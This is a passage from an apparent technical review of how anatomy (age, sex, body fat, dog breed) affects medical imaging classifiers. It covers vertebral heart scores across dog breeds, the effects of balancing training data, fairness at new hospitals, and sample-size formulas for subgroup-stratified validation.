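When it used the whole body, the classifier did no better than guessing until the team split the children by age or sex. When they split by both, accuracy ranged from 70% for girls under 24 months to 98.3% for older girls. Medialdea and colleagues conclude that a classifier must account for age and sex.

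That is plausible, but the left-arm results suggest that the whole-body figures exaggerate the effect. With the arm alone, a single classifier for all the children was right 90.4% of the time, and splitting them made much less difference. The near-chance result for the whole body may be partly a statistical artefact. The outlines give 284 independent numbers per child, close to the number of children, and classifiers of this type can be least reliable when the two counts are similar. Splitting the sample moves the counts apart, so accuracy could rise even if age and sex had no effect. Splitting the children at random into groups of the same size would test this.

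The arm results also come from an unusually easy comparison, because the team sorted the children by weight-for-height or upper-arm circumference and left out everyone between the two extremes. A tape measure around the arm already identifies many severely malnourished children. The planned phone app for community health workers would have to assess the children in between, whose arms differ much less from those of healthy children.

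## Heart size in dogs of different breeds

A dog's normal heart size depends on its breed. Dogs vary 50-fold in size, and the chests of a bulldog, a dachshund and a German shepherd look very different on an X-ray (Banzato, Wodzinski and colleagues, 2021, *Automatic classification of canine thoracic radiographs using deep learning*). Vets still use one measurement for all breeds, the vertebral heart score (VHS), and several programs now take it automatically.

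### Measuring a heart in vertebrae

The score uses the dog's own spine as a ruler, which puts a Chihuahua and a Great Dane on the same scale. The vet takes an X-ray from the side and then

1. measures the heart's long axis, from the fork of the windpipe to the heart's lower tip;
2. measures its short axis, at right angles to the first line where the heart is widest;
3. lays both lengths along the spine, each starting at the front edge of the fourth thoracic vertebra (T4), and counts the vertebrae they cover to the nearest tenth;
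4. adds the two counts.

Software usually divides instead of counting:

VHS = (long axis + short axis) / average vertebra length.

The average vertebra length is a fifth of the distance from the front of T4 to the front of T9. If that distance is 7.5 cm, the average is 1.5 cm, and a heart with axes of 8.3 and 6.7 cm scores (8.3 + 6.7) / 1.5 = 10.0. Sykes, Gordon and colleagues (2026) compared counting vertebrae with dividing by their average length in 1,057 dogs and found an average difference of only 0.1 vertebrae (*Validation of deep learning enabled software MetronMind to measure vertebral heart size*).

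The score can determine whether a dog gets treatment. Many older small dogs have a leaking mitral valve, and the drug pimobendan delays symptoms once the heart has enlarged. Ultrasound is the best way to check for enlargement, but the US has only about 400 veterinary cardiologists, according to a 2026 press release from Texas A&M. When ultrasound is unavailable, consensus guidelines treat a score of 11.5 or more as a sign of an enlarged heart.

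### One cut-off for every breed

The 1995 study that introduced the score measured 100 healthy dogs of various breeds and found an average of 9.7, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a range of 8.5 to 10.6. *Vertebral Heart Score and Vertebral Left Atrial Size as Radiographic Measurements* (Baisan and Vulpe, 2025) collects later results for single breeds, many of which are higher. The last two columns below estimate how many healthy dogs would exceed each limit if scores within a breed follow a bell curve.

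| Breed | Healthy dogs measured | VHS (mean ± SD) | Above 10.6 | 11.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 81 | 9.53 ± 0.46 | 1% | under 1% |
| German shepherd | 100 | 9.8 ± 0.5 | 5% | under 1% |
| Doberman | 20 | 10.0 ± 0.6 | 16% | under 1% |
| Labrador | 25 | 10.8 ± 0.6 | 63% | 12% |
| Boxer | 20 | 11.6 ± 0.8 | 89% | 55% |
| Boston terrier | 19 | 11.7 ± 1.4 | 78% | 56% |
| French and English bulldogs | 30 | 12.7 ± 1.7 | 89% | 76% |

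With a cut-off of 11.5, a vet would call more than half of healthy boxers diseased. The same cut-off can miss disease in breeds with low scores. A Maltese with a score of 11.0 is more than three standard deviations above its breed's average but would be classed as normal. The guidelines accept a "comparable breed-adjusted" score in place of 11.5, but a vet can only adjust for a breed if somebody has measured enough healthy dogs of it.

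Reference ranges should come from more than 120 animals, but few breed studies include that many, according to Clinician's Brief's *Vertebral Heart Scale Reference Intervals for Small Breed Dogs* (2025). None of the samples in the table is that large. Two studies of healthy Cavalier King Charles spaniels, with 20 and 30 dogs, found average heart sizes of 10.6 and 10.1 vertebrae.

Larger samples can change these estimates. In *Breed-specific vertebral heart size and vertebral left atrial size reference intervals*, Murphy, Munoz and colleagues (2025) measured 196 Boston terriers and put the normal range for vertebral heart size at 9.7 to 13.0. If that range covers the middle 95% of a bell curve, about 43% of healthy Boston terriers score at or above the general cut-off of 11.5, rather than 56%. That is still far too many for the cut-off to be useful in this breed.

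### When the ruler varies

A breed can have a high normal score because its hearts are large or because its vertebrae are short. Ultrasound measures the heart without reference to the spine, and *Left ventricular M‐mode prediction intervals in 7651 dogs* (2020) reports that most of the sighthound breeds it covers have larger hearts than other dogs of the same weight. That probably explains much of the whippet's average score of 11.0. Miniature Schnauzers seem to score high because of their spines. *The Differences in Radiographic Vertebral Size in Dogs* (Phansangiemjit, Kasemjiwat and colleagues, 2024) reports that their vertebrae are naturally short and that vets have wrongly diagnosed enlarged hearts in them as a result.

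Phansangiemjit and colleagues measured vertebrae in 258 dogs and found shorter ones in barrel-chested dogs than in deep-chested or round-chested dogs. However, they did not adjust for body weight, which had a correlation of 0.89 with the length of T4. Barrel-chested dogs may have shorter vertebrae simply because they are smaller, in which case their hearts would be smaller too and the score would hardly change.

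Deformed vertebrae are a clearer problem. Many bulldogs and Boston terriers have hemivertebrae, which are vertebrae that only partly formed. Suppose one of the first vertebrae after T4 is half the normal length. Both heart measurements start at T4 and span the short vertebra, so each increases by half a vertebra, and a score of 9.7 becomes 10.7 with no change in the heart. Software that uses the average length of five vertebrae does no better, because the short one lowers the average by a tenth and raises the score to 9.7 / 0.9 = 10.8.

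In *Vertebral Heart Scores in Eight Dog Breeds*, Jepsen-Grant, Pollard and Johnson (2012) found significantly higher scores in bulldogs (p = 0.028) and Boston terriers (p = 0.0004) with abnormal vertebrae than in those without. The ratio of chest depth to chest width had no significant effect. In these breeds, the spine may affect the score more than the shape of the chest does, though the team judged the hearts normal by X-ray and physical examination, without ultrasound.

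### RadAnalyzer

RadAnalyzer is a web and smartphone program that measures VHS from an X-ray or from a photograph of one on a screen. It locates eleven landmarks on the heart and spine, adjusts them using geometric rules and calculates the score. Its developers trained it on 801 X-rays. *Validation of deep learning enabled web based and smartphone optimized application RadAnalyzer* (Gordon, Reyes and colleagues, 2026) compared its measurements with those of one trained observer on X-rays of 1,058 dogs from a single centre.

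The average difference was 0.002 vertebrae, so the program had practically no overall bias. The 95% limits of agreement were −0.85 to 0.86. In a 2005 study, 16 people measuring the same X-rays differed by 1.0 vertebra on average. RadAnalyzer therefore seems to agree with this observer about as well as people agree with one another. This result may make the program look slightly better than it is, because the same cardiologist had trained both the observer and the person who marked up the training images. Observers from another school might place the landmarks differently.

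The program tended to score very large hearts too low. The fitted line was

RadAnalyzer's score = 0.91 × observer's score + 0.97,

which turns a 15.0 into a 14.6 but an 11.5 into an 11.4. Gordon and colleagues consider misclassification unlikely because the cut-off lies well inside the range of scores they measured. That answers the worry about very large hearts, which are over the limit either way. It does not help with dogs near the limit, where a difference of 0.85 could take a dog from 11.5 to below 10.7. They also put the cut-off at about 12.5, a full vertebra above the one in the guidelines.

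The number of breeds is given as 80 in the abstract and 106 in the results section. Cavaliers made up 28.4% of the dogs, or about 300, followed by Dobermans (7.7%), Labradors (7.2%) and boxers (6.3%). No other breed reached 5%. The remaining breeds averaged about seven dogs each if the abstract is right, or five if the results section is right. Either number is too small to test the program breed by breed.

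The only breed comparison was between Cavaliers and all other dogs combined. Gordon and colleagues describe the results as consistent but give no figures, and they don't break the results down by chest shape. If the combined group included only a few bulldogs among Dobermans and Labradors, a large error in the bulldogs could go unnoticed.

Gordon and colleagues also left out some of the hardest cases. They excluded X-rays with poor exposure or hidden landmarks, and dogs with active heart failure or cloudy lungs. They used only images of dogs lying on their right side, although the program cannot distinguish right from left. Sykes and colleagues, who tested a rival program called MetronMind, also used 1,058 dogs, with the same median age, median weight and share of Cavaliers, so these were almost certainly the same animals. They report excluding dogs with malformed vertebrae. If the dogs were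 the same, RadAnalyzer's test contained none of the spines most likely to distort the score.

RadAnalyzer can reject a poor image, as BoneXpert rejects some images of malformed hands. But RadAnalyzer returned a heart score for all 1,058 dogs, so the study can't be used to judge whether it rejects the right images. It failed to measure the left atrium, one of the heart's upper chambers, in 73 dogs, while the observer failed in four. Knowing the breeds of those 73 dogs would be useful.

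The study was not independent of the product. The paper lists the company among its authors' affiliations, and according to the Texas A&M press release, two authors, Reyes and Baibos-Reyes, built the prototype as students. Gordon, who led the study, had wanted a tool that worked on a phone. MetronMind's developer also co-wrote the paper on MetronMind and ran the X-rays through the software himself.

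### A correct measurement and a wrong diagnosis

If a healthy boxer has a true score of 11.8 and RadAnalyzer measures it correctly, a vet who applies the 11.5 cut-off will still conclude that the heart is enlarged. Retraining the program on thousands of boxers would not help, because its measurement was already right. The vet needs a limit that fits boxers, just as a bone-age program that reads the atlas perfectly still needs an atlas that fits today's children.

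A test against ultrasound can reveal this kind of mistake, but agreement with a human observer can't, since the observer's 11.8 leads to the same wrong conclusion. Güder, Kot and Szatmári (2026), in *Utility of the Heart-to-Single Vertebra Ratio*, ran MetronMind on X-rays of 93 dogs with mitral valve disease who had an ultrasound on the same day. The ultrasound showed an enlarged heart in 58. MetronMind's score had an AUROC of 0.861, and at a cut-off of 11.35 its sensitivity was 75.9% and its specificity 82.9%. Güder and colleagues chose that cut-off using the same dogs, so results on new dogs would probably be slightly worse.

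The study included no boxers, pugs, Boston terriers, bulldogs or sighthounds, and most of its 34 breeds had too few dogs for separate results. The 82.9% specificity therefore applies to dogs whose normal scores mostly fall below the cut-off. Based on the table above, specificity in boxers could be below 50% even if MetronMind measured every heart perfectly.

Measuring the heart against a single vertebra might avoid errors from a deformed one elsewhere in the spine. Güder and colleagues tried this with the seventh thoracic vertebra, and AUROC fell to 0.769, perhaps because a small error in one short length has a large effect on the score. But they had excluded dogs with abnormal vertebrae, the group the method might help. *Deep learning framework for vertebral heart size and cardiothoracic ratio estimation* (Mekonnen, Puig and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that always divides by the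 length of the sixth thoracic vertebra. If that vertebra were half its normal length, the score would double. The study also pooled dogs and cats, so the program's close agreement with experts (a correlation of 0.922) is little evidence of how well it works on any one body type.

Breed tables don't help with mixed-breed dogs, the largest group in Güder's study, but a correction based on the X-ray itself would. In *Thoracic Vertebral Length-to-Height Ratio, a Promising Parameter*, Tangpakornsak, Saisawart and colleagues (2023) ranked breeds by the ratio of vertebral length to vertebral height, and the ranking correlated with the breeds' published heart scores. Software could measure that ratio in any dog. However, Phansangiemjit and colleagues found no significant difference in the ratio for T4 between chest types, so it may not capture enough of the variation.

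### Classifiers that answer "enlarged" or "normal"

Other programs classify the heart directly, without measuring it. In *Use of deep learning to detect cardiomegaly on thoracic radiographs in dogs* (2020), Burti, Longhin Osti and colleagues trained four networks on 1,153 X-rays and tested them on 315 from a newer machine at the same hospital. AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.973. The team had labelled each training image by comparing the dog's VHS with the normal range for its breed, and they concluded from the high accuracy that the networks had learned to allow for breed differences.

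That is possible, since a network can learn a separate rule for a group it can recognise. But Burti and colleagues report no accuracy by breed, and some of the rules they taught the network look wrong. Where they had no range for a breed, they used 9.2 to 10.2, which is the 1995 average plus or minus one standard deviation. They acknowledge that the upper limit would label 16% of normal dogs as having enlarged hearts. By the figures in the table, it would mislabel about 93% of healthy bulldogs.

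Two of their examples show how this affects the results. They count a bulldog with a score of 11.3 as a correctly detected case of an enlarged heart, although healthy bulldogs average 12.7. They count a pug with a score of 11.7 as a missed case because the network classified its heart as normal. Murphy and colleagues later measured 391 healthy pugs and put the normal range at 9.7 to 12.0, so the network may have correctly classified a mislabeled dog.

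Banzato and colleagues, from the same group in Padua, trained networks to detect several findings. Three radiologists judged heart size by experience and checked unclear cases against breed ranges. For enlarged hearts, the better network had an AUROC of 0.92 on images from the machine used in training and 0.89 on images from a second machine. With the threshold set to catch 95% of enlarged hearts, specificity was only 52% and 59%, so the network also flagged over 40% of the other dogs. This study doesn't give results by breed either, so we can't tell whether those false alarms were mostly in boxers and bulldogs. If they were, the first thing to check would be how normal heart size was defined.

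RadAnalyzer is also easier to correct than a direct classifier. A vet who learns that 11.5 is wrong for boxers can apply a new limit to RadAnalyzer's scores the same day, and can see on the image where the program placed its landmarks. In a direct classifier, the old limit is part of the training labels, so correcting it means relabelling the boxers and retraining the network.

### Comparing a dog with itself

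Repeated X-rays of the same dog avoid much of the breed problem, because the dog's earlier score serves as the baseline. Baisan and Vulpe cite a study of Cavaliers in which a rise of more than 0.08 vertebrae a month was associated with heart failure. Gordon argues in the press release that AI tools suit this kind of tracking because they have "essentially zero measurement variability".

That is true when the program measures the same image twice, but a follow-up visit produces a new image. The score differs by about 0.36 vertebrae between the phases of a single heartbeat, and in 445 dogs MetronMind's scores differed by 0.31 on average between left-side and right-side X-rays. A rise of 0.08 a month adds up to about 0.5 in half a year, not much more than either of these differences. Neither validation study X-rayed the same dogs twice on one day in the same position, which would have shown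 how small a change the programs can detect.

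## What broader training data achieved across the cases

The table compares the seven cases. Where several teams studied the same case, its row gives one experiment that changed the training data or, if none did, one that measured the gap.

| Case | Anatomical difference | Gap at first | Added to training | Gap afterwards | Cost to the original group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organs on CT, ages 0 to 2 | Organ size and shape, fat between organs | Dice 0.07 to 0.65, against 0.80 to 0.92 in adults | Children's scans, total still about 300 | Above 0.85 for every organ | No significant loss |
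| Syndromes from faces | Normal features and signs of disease vary with ancestry | Top-1 accuracy about 48% for non-Europeans, 56% for Europeans | Non-European faces as a third of the images, total unchanged | About 64% against 52% | 3.8 points |
| Bone age in South Korea | Bones may mature earlier or later than in the atlas | Average error of 10.5 and 11.0 months at two hospitals | Korean X-rays labelled with true age | 8.2 and 9.5 months | Not measured |
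| Heart outlines on MRI | Tissue around the heart, possibly fat | Dice 0.924 for Black subjects, 0.953 for White subjects | Black subjects as a quarter of the set, total unchanged | 0.956 against 0.954 | None |
| Chest X-rays of women and men | Breast tissue and chest shape, though breast tissue explains little | Lower AUROC for the sex missing from training | Equal numbers of women and men | About as good as training on that sex alone, but some gaps remained | Little or none |
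| Organs on ultrasound, BMI of 30 or more | Fat weakens the echoes | Sensitivity 72%, against 81% in lighter patients | Nothing | Not tested | Not tested |
| Dogs' hearts | Heart size and vertebra length vary by breed | About 55% of healthy boxers at or above the cut-off | Nothing | Not tested | Not tested |

The rows use different measures, so their gaps can't be ranked by size. In the CT, face and heart experiments, the new images replaced some of the original group's images, and accuracy fell measurably only for European faces. The higher figure for non-European faces after retraining doesn't mean that the network is now biased towards them, because the groups had different disorders.

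### When the training mix matters

Adding images of a group does not always raise accuracy for that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to predict when it would. They used four datasets: chest X-rays with and without fluid around the lungs, photographs of skin lesions, online comments that might be toxic, and red or green handwritten digits that a model had to sort into odd and even.

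For each dataset, the researchers trained a model on a random part of the data. They then retrained its last layer on 11 sets of equal size, in which one subgroup's share rose from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They repeated this for many ways of dividing the data in two, such as by sex, age or X-ray view.

Changing the mix of training data changed accuracy by anywhere from nothing to about 14 points between the two most extreme mixes. The X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not the retraining set included any. This result is weak evidence about infants, because children make up less than 1% of the X-ray collection (MIMIC-CXR), according to *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging*. The skin model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source collection if retraining had left that collection out.

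Three common explanations did not consistently predict which subgroups would benefit: that the subgroup had been rare in the first round of training, that the model had started out worse on it, or that it had an unusual share of positive cases. For instance, patients with tubes or other devices on their X-rays made up less than a fifth of the first training set, but giving them a larger share of the second brought no improvement.

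Alloula and colleagues propose that the mix matters when the model already represents the two subgroups differently. As in GestaltMatcher, the numbers from the second-to-last layer place each image on a kind of map. The team measured how far apart the subgroups were on this map, comparing only cases with the same diagnosis. Their measure, total variation distance, is 0 if the subgroups are spread identically and 1 if they don't overlap.

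They also proved a limit for models in which only the last layer changes. If the distance is at most ε, then for two training mixes

difference in subgroup accuracy ≤ 2ε + difference in overall accuracy.

With ε = 0.02 and overall accuracies 0.01 apart, a subgroup's accuracy can differ by at most 0.05. This limit means that the mix matters little when subgroups are close together, but the mix doesn't necessarily matter when they are far apart. The limit is also loose in practice, since even random halves of the digit images had an estimated distance of roughly 0.08, which would allow a difference of 0.16.

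The measurements are therefore more useful than the proof. In all three real datasets, subgroups that lay further apart were more sensitive to the mix. When the team retrained whole networks or trained them from scratch, the effects were up to ten times as large, and the correlations ranged from a weak 0.33 to a strong 0.93. The team also trained a model to bring the subgroups closer together, and its sensitivity to the mix fell from 0.01 to 0.00. That fits the hypothesis, but the sensitivity was already so small that the drop is weak evidence that distance between subgroups causes it.

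The team then tried the method on two large pretrained radiology models. Imaging differences, such as the X-ray view, separated patients most, followed by age, ethnicity and sex. As predicted, balancing the retraining data by view or procedure raised average subgroup accuracy by 2 or 3 points (the paper gives both figures), while balancing by sex or race did little.

This may explain why the accuracy gap in the heart scans changed a great deal with the training mix, even though race was equally easy to read from the segmentation network's internal numbers under every mix. Alloula and colleagues also found that separation stayed roughly constant across mixes. If they are right, separation determines how strongly the mix affects the accuracy gap, and the mix then determines the gap's size. But nobody has measured separation in the heart networks.

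A developer could use the method to decide which patients to recruit first, but measuring the distance requires some images from both groups. A hospital with no images of infants would have to collect some before it could learn how many more it needs. The distance estimates are also too high in small samples, and the smallest subgroup of skin images had only 60.

### Breadth and volume

When a hospital adds children's X-rays to an adult training set, it increases both the range of bodies and the number of images, so either could explain an improvement. Experiments that keep the number of images fixed avoid this problem.

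Large collections can still include few children. *Artificial intelligence in paediatric chest imaging* lists four public sets of about 112,000 to 377,000 chest X-rays, in which children account for about 3% at most. Laborie and colleagues describe a pneumonia model trained on seven public collections in which children made up under 5%. On the children's X-rays from Guangzhou, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.91 to 0.99 for models trained on children.

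Those child-trained models had the advantage of training on images from the same hospital. Another adult-trained network reached 0.82 on the same X-rays, so performance depends on more than the training population.

*Deep learning-based auto-contouring of organs/structures-at-risk for pediatric upper abdominal radiotherapy* (2024) reports that a network trained on only ten children outlined organs better than TotalSegmentator. The test patients came from the team's own hospital, so the network may have learned that hospital's outlining habits as well as anatomy. Even so, training on ten suitable scans can evidently work better than training on many unsuitable ones.

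*A4-MR* (Dsouza, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a GE Healthcare study, more directly separated the effect of training on more scanner makes from the effect of training on more data. The researchers took an encoder they had trained on about 50,000 varied MRI examinations, left it unchanged, and trained small classifiers on its output, so their comparisons apply only to this final step.

In prostate cancer, classifiers trained only on scans from GE machines lost 10 to 18 points of AUROC on Siemens scans. A classifier trained on both makes did as well as one trained only on Siemens scans, with the same total number of scans, so the number of scans was not the problem. Cropping the scans to the area around the prostate shrank the loss from training on the other make to 1 point. As with the heart scans, much of the loss seems to have come from parts of the image outside the organ.

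The results for sex are harder to interpret. The table gives AUROC for distinguishing people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people on brain scans.

| Training set | Tested on women | Tested on men |
|---|---|---|
| Women only | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| Men only | 0.848 | 0.859 |
| Everyone | 0.870 | 0.892 |

Training on the patient's own sex gave no advantage, and Dsouza and colleagues conclude that the classifier needed more data rather than sex-specific data. That is plausible, but the combined set was both larger and more varied than the two single-sex sets. Dsouza and colleagues report no results for a mixed-sex set as small as the single-sex ones, so some of the gain from the combined set could come from its variety rather than its size.

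The effect of the training data also depended on the task. When the classifiers estimated a person's age from the brain scan instead, training on the other sex gave worse results with every encoder compared.

Broader training data can even do harm if the new images introduce a shortcut. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to find pneumothorax in PadChest images. The images came from two scanners in nearly equal numbers, but 270 of the 306 training images with a pneumothorax came from one of them, a Philips, so the networks could use the scanner as a cue for the diagnosis.

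A network trained on all the data had an AUROC of 0.796 overall, but only 0.636 on images from the first scanner and 0.525 on images from the second. Given the counts in the test set, a classifier that recognised only the scanner would score about 0.73 overall, so much of the network's apparent skill could come from telling the scanners apart. The second scanner contributed only three positive test images, so the 0.525 is a very imprecise estimate.

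In the same study, a network trained only on men did slightly better on women (0.812) than one trained on both sexes (0.802) or only on women (0.771). This is weak evidence against broader training data, because the men's training set had 196 images with a pneumothorax and the women's had only 110. The test also included only 27 affected women, so the small differences could be chance.

Adding variety to the training data also brings diminishing returns. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) measured how consistently networks handled images of the same tissue slide from different scanners. Consistency improved as the team trained on more scanner types but levelled off at five, and adding a scanner similar to one already in the set helped little. If the same holds for bodies, money would be better spent recruiting a few patients from each missing body type than many from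 one.

### Fairness at a new hospital

A developer who closes a gap between patient groups at one hospital can't assume it will stay closed at the next. Yang, Zhang and colleagues made an early case for this in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023). They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on the Boston collection, covering four diagnostic tasks, four patient traits and six training methods. For most tasks, they measured unfairness as the difference between groups in the share of diseased patients the model missed.

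With ordinary training, that difference for an enlarged heart was about 20 points between the youngest and oldest adults. Several correction methods closed it with little change in AUROC. The team then tested the models on X-rays from five other collections. Models with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher AUROC elsewhere, but fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of the 16 combinations of task and trait, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the link was weak.

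Moving a model to a new hospital can open a gap between groups because the move affects one group more than another. Yang and colleagues took a model trained at Stanford that declared sick men and sick women healthy equally often. In Boston, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. A correction may also offset a pattern in one hospital's patients, such as which of them have chest drains, that doesn't exist at the next hospital.

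Yang and colleagues advised choosing models for which a patient's group is hardest to predict from the model's internal numbers. Across 42 combinations of dataset, task and patient trait, this left smaller gaps between groups at new hospitals than choosing the model that had been fairest in Boston. They report a p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ for the difference. A rank test on 42 settings can't produce a value that small, so they probably ran it on 1,000 random resamples of those settings, which would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

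A later paper, *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026), disputes the reasoning behind that advice. It shows that removing all information about the group forces errors when disease rates differ, because the model must then flag the same share of each group. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have the disease, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%.

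The alternative is to hide the group only among patients with the same diagnosis. This allows disease rates to differ between groups and pushes the groups towards equal error rates. But it can erase real differences, for example if one group's disease is usually more advanced.

In the experiments, hiding the group entirely did the most obvious harm outside medical imaging, where the gap in error rates rose from 0.05 to 0.31 in one dataset. On two chest X-ray tasks, hiding the group narrowed the gap from 0.10 to 0.05 and from 0.09 to 0.05, and the second method narrowed it to 0.02 and 0.01. AUROC fell by only 0.01 with either method.

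The drawback on X-rays was a wider gap between women and men in how well predicted probabilities matched true disease rates. Neither method hid sex completely, so the results don't show what hiding it completely would do.

Parikh and colleagues did not test their models at a new hospital, so Yang's finding about transfer still stands, but the theory behind the recommended remedy looks weaker. Differences in anatomy are another reason for caution, because a network trained to ignore every sign of age must treat an infant's thymus like a similar shadow in an adult.

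### What more data can fix

More images of the missing group should help when the images contain the relevant information and the labels are right. Infants' organs on CT are the clearest example, and the heart scans also fit. Faces fit in part, though some disorders have so few patients that a balanced collection may not be possible. Young children can remain difficult even after suitable training. In the study of abdominal radiotherapy, children aged 0 to 2 still had the lowest Dice scores, which the paper attributes to small numbers, more varied anatomy and the difficulty of scanning young children.

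Assessments of bone age and dogs' hearts need new reference standards. In these cases, more images help only if someone uses them to set new limits or labels, as the Korean team did. Some errors come from the program, as in Georgia, so a developer should compare its results with those of local readers before attributing errors to the atlas.

The images themselves may limit performance on abdominal CT of very thin patients and on some ultrasound scans of heavy patients. The evidence is incomplete in both cases, and better training might still help the ultrasound network detect some of the organs it missed.

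The gap between women and men on chest X-rays doesn't fit any of these explanations well. The evidence is stronger for chest drains, wrong labels and thresholds than for anatomy, so a developer would do better to correct those before collecting more X-rays of women.

### One broad model or several adapted ones

A single broad model of faces can use what patients have in common without sorting them into groups. This argument for broad models applies to other images too, and the CT evidence supports it. Laborie and colleagues report that a network trained on adults and children outlined children's organs as well as one trained only on children, with no significant difference between them. In the radiotherapy study, pooling two dissimilar collections of children's scans produced a more robust network without a significant loss of performance on either collection.

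Developers can also extend a trained model to other age groups while preserving its accuracy on adults. *Unlocking Robust Segmentation Across All Age Groups via Continual Learning* (2024) proposes doing this for CT through rehearsal, in which the network continues to train on old cases alongside new ones. The earlier brain study applied the same principle by mixing adult scans into fine-tuning, and its model kept slightly more of its accuracy on adults.

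Adapted models are easier to justify than broadly trained ones when the disease itself is different. In *Pediatric Personalized Deep Learning Models for Segmentation of Hepatoblastoma*, a liver model trained on adults did badly on hepatoblastoma, a tumour of early childhood, and adding healthy children's livers to its training data might not have helped much. Narrow tasks in one population, such as screening Congolese children for Down syndrome, are also good candidates for adapted models. But most adapted models were tested at the hospitals that supplied their training images, which probably exaggerates their advantage.

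Adaptation can also fail for technical reasons. The segmentation software in *PSAT* (2025) derives some of its settings from a set of scans before training begins. The team found it "extremely challenging" to take these settings from children's scans, train on adults and then fine-tune on children.

For most of the tasks here, a broad model with local adjustments seems to be the best starting point. Those adjustments are still needed when AUROC is equal across groups. Dsouza and colleagues found no significant difference in AUROC between age groups for Alzheimer's disease. At a single threshold, however, their classifier detected 57% of cases in the younger patients and 83% in the older ones, and its false positive rate among healthy people was 0% in the younger group and 17% in the older one. A hospital could set a separate threshold for each age group without training a second model.

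## How to validate a classifier by body type

Subgroup-stratified validation tests a classifier separately in each subgroup, with enough patients in each to give a reliable result. It shows which patients the classifier fails and how often, which a hospital needs to know before choosing between a new threshold, new training data and a second model. Much of the work comes before testing, because the choice of subgroups determines how many patients are needed.

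### Choosing the subgroups

A subgroup is worth testing if its anatomy could plausibly change the image or what the image means. The tester should be able to explain the effect in advance, such as a thymus resembling an enlarged heart or fat weakening an ultrasound echo. Measuring the anatomy itself is then best, because the usual subgroup labels may not reflect it.

| Test | What to measure | Usual label | Problem with the label |
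|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays of children | Age in months, chest width | Under 18 | Combines infants with teenagers, whose chests are almost adult |
| Abdominal ultrasound | Depth of tissue above the organ | BMI | People with the same BMI carry fat in different places |
| Heart MRI | Thickness of fat on the scan | Race | Fat varies widely within each race |
| Dogs' hearts | Breed, vertebra length | Body weight | A boxer and a Labrador can weigh the same |

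Most of these measurements are easy to get. Image files usually record the patient's age, and software can measure chest width or fat thickness on existing scans.

Race and sex are poor substitutes for anatomy when something else causes the errors. On chest X-rays, drains explained a gap between men and women better than breast tissue did, so a developer who tested only by sex would have found the gap but not how to fix it. Race and sex still belong in the test, because unequal error rates matter to patients whatever the cause. A racial gap that remains after adjusting for body measurements also suggests that something important is unmeasured. For software that recognises syndromes from faces, ancestry is closer to the cause of errors, because no single measurement captures which facial features are normal in a population.

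The tester should fix the boundaries between subgroups before seeing any results, since boundaries drawn around the errors exaggerate the gap. Very wide subgroups can also hide failures. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) tested a network that detects enlarged hearts on 22,281 chest X-rays from Stanford. Its sensitivity was 0.51 for patients aged 0 to 60, one of the conventional subgroups. A failure confined to the youngest of these patients would barely change that figure.

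The number of subgroups grows quickly when bands are narrow. Four age bands, three BMI bands and two sexes make 24 combinations, and each needs its own patients. A realistic plan is to test each trait separately, and to test a combination only when there is a specific reason to.

### How many patients each subgroup needs

The simplest aim is to estimate sensitivity in one subgroup precisely enough to act on it. For an expected sensitivity p and a margin of error d, the number of diseased patients needed for a 95% confidence interval is about

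n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d².

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a margin of 0.05, this gives 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0025, or 139 diseased patients. If 5% of patients have the disease, finding 139 of them takes 139 / 0.05 = 2,780 patients from that subgroup alone. Specificity rarely determines the sample size, because the other 2,641 patients are healthy.

A much smaller test doesn't answer the question. If a classifier detects the disease in 18 of 20 infants who have it, its sensitivity is again 0.90, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97.

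Comparing two subgroups takes more patients. Testers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the difference is real. To detect a difference between sensitivities p₁ and p₂, each group then needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

diseased patients. For 0.90 against 0.80 the answer is 196, or about 200, which means 4,000 patients per group at 5% prevalence. Halving the gap, to 0.90 against 0.85, raises the number to about 680.

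When patients with the unusual body type are scarce, adding more ordinary patients helps only up to a point. If the subgroup has the lower sensitivity and the comparison group has ten times as many diseased patients, the subgroup still needs about 133 diseased patients. Enlarging the comparison group further cannot reduce that number below about 125.

These formulas count patients, and several images of one patient are worth less than the same number of images of different people. If each patient contributes m images, and results on the same patient's images have a correlation of ρ, then n images are worth about

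n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The ultrasound study of abdominal organs had about ten videos per patient. With an assumed correlation of 0.3, its 124 videos of heavier patients would be worth 124 / 3.7, or about 34.

Testers can avoid screening thousands of people by collecting known cases from hospital records, ideally at hospitals that supplied no training data. If the cases are typical, this gives valid estimates of sensitivity and specificity, but not of the share of alarms that are false. The records may also contain mostly advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

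### Rare anatomies

Few hospitals see 139 diseased patients with a rare anatomy, so several have to pool their results. Each hospital can keep its images, run the model itself, and share four counts for each subgroup: diseased patients flagged, diseased patients missed, healthy patients flagged, and healthy patients cleared.

Simply adding up the counts is risky. If most of the infants come from one hospital with old equipment, infants will look harder to diagnose than they are. A safer method compares the subgroup with other patients inside each hospital and then averages the differences, giving more weight to the precise ones:

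pooled difference = Σ(difference / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²),

where SE is the standard error of each hospital's difference. Suppose that sensitivity is lower in the subgroup by 0.12, 0.04 and 0.10 at three hospitals, with standard errors of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.10. The pooled difference is 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.01 to 0.16. That is still inconclusive, but it is narrower than any of the three intervals alone.

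A statistical model can also borrow strength, which means using results from other subgroups to steady the estimate for a small one. In a simple version,

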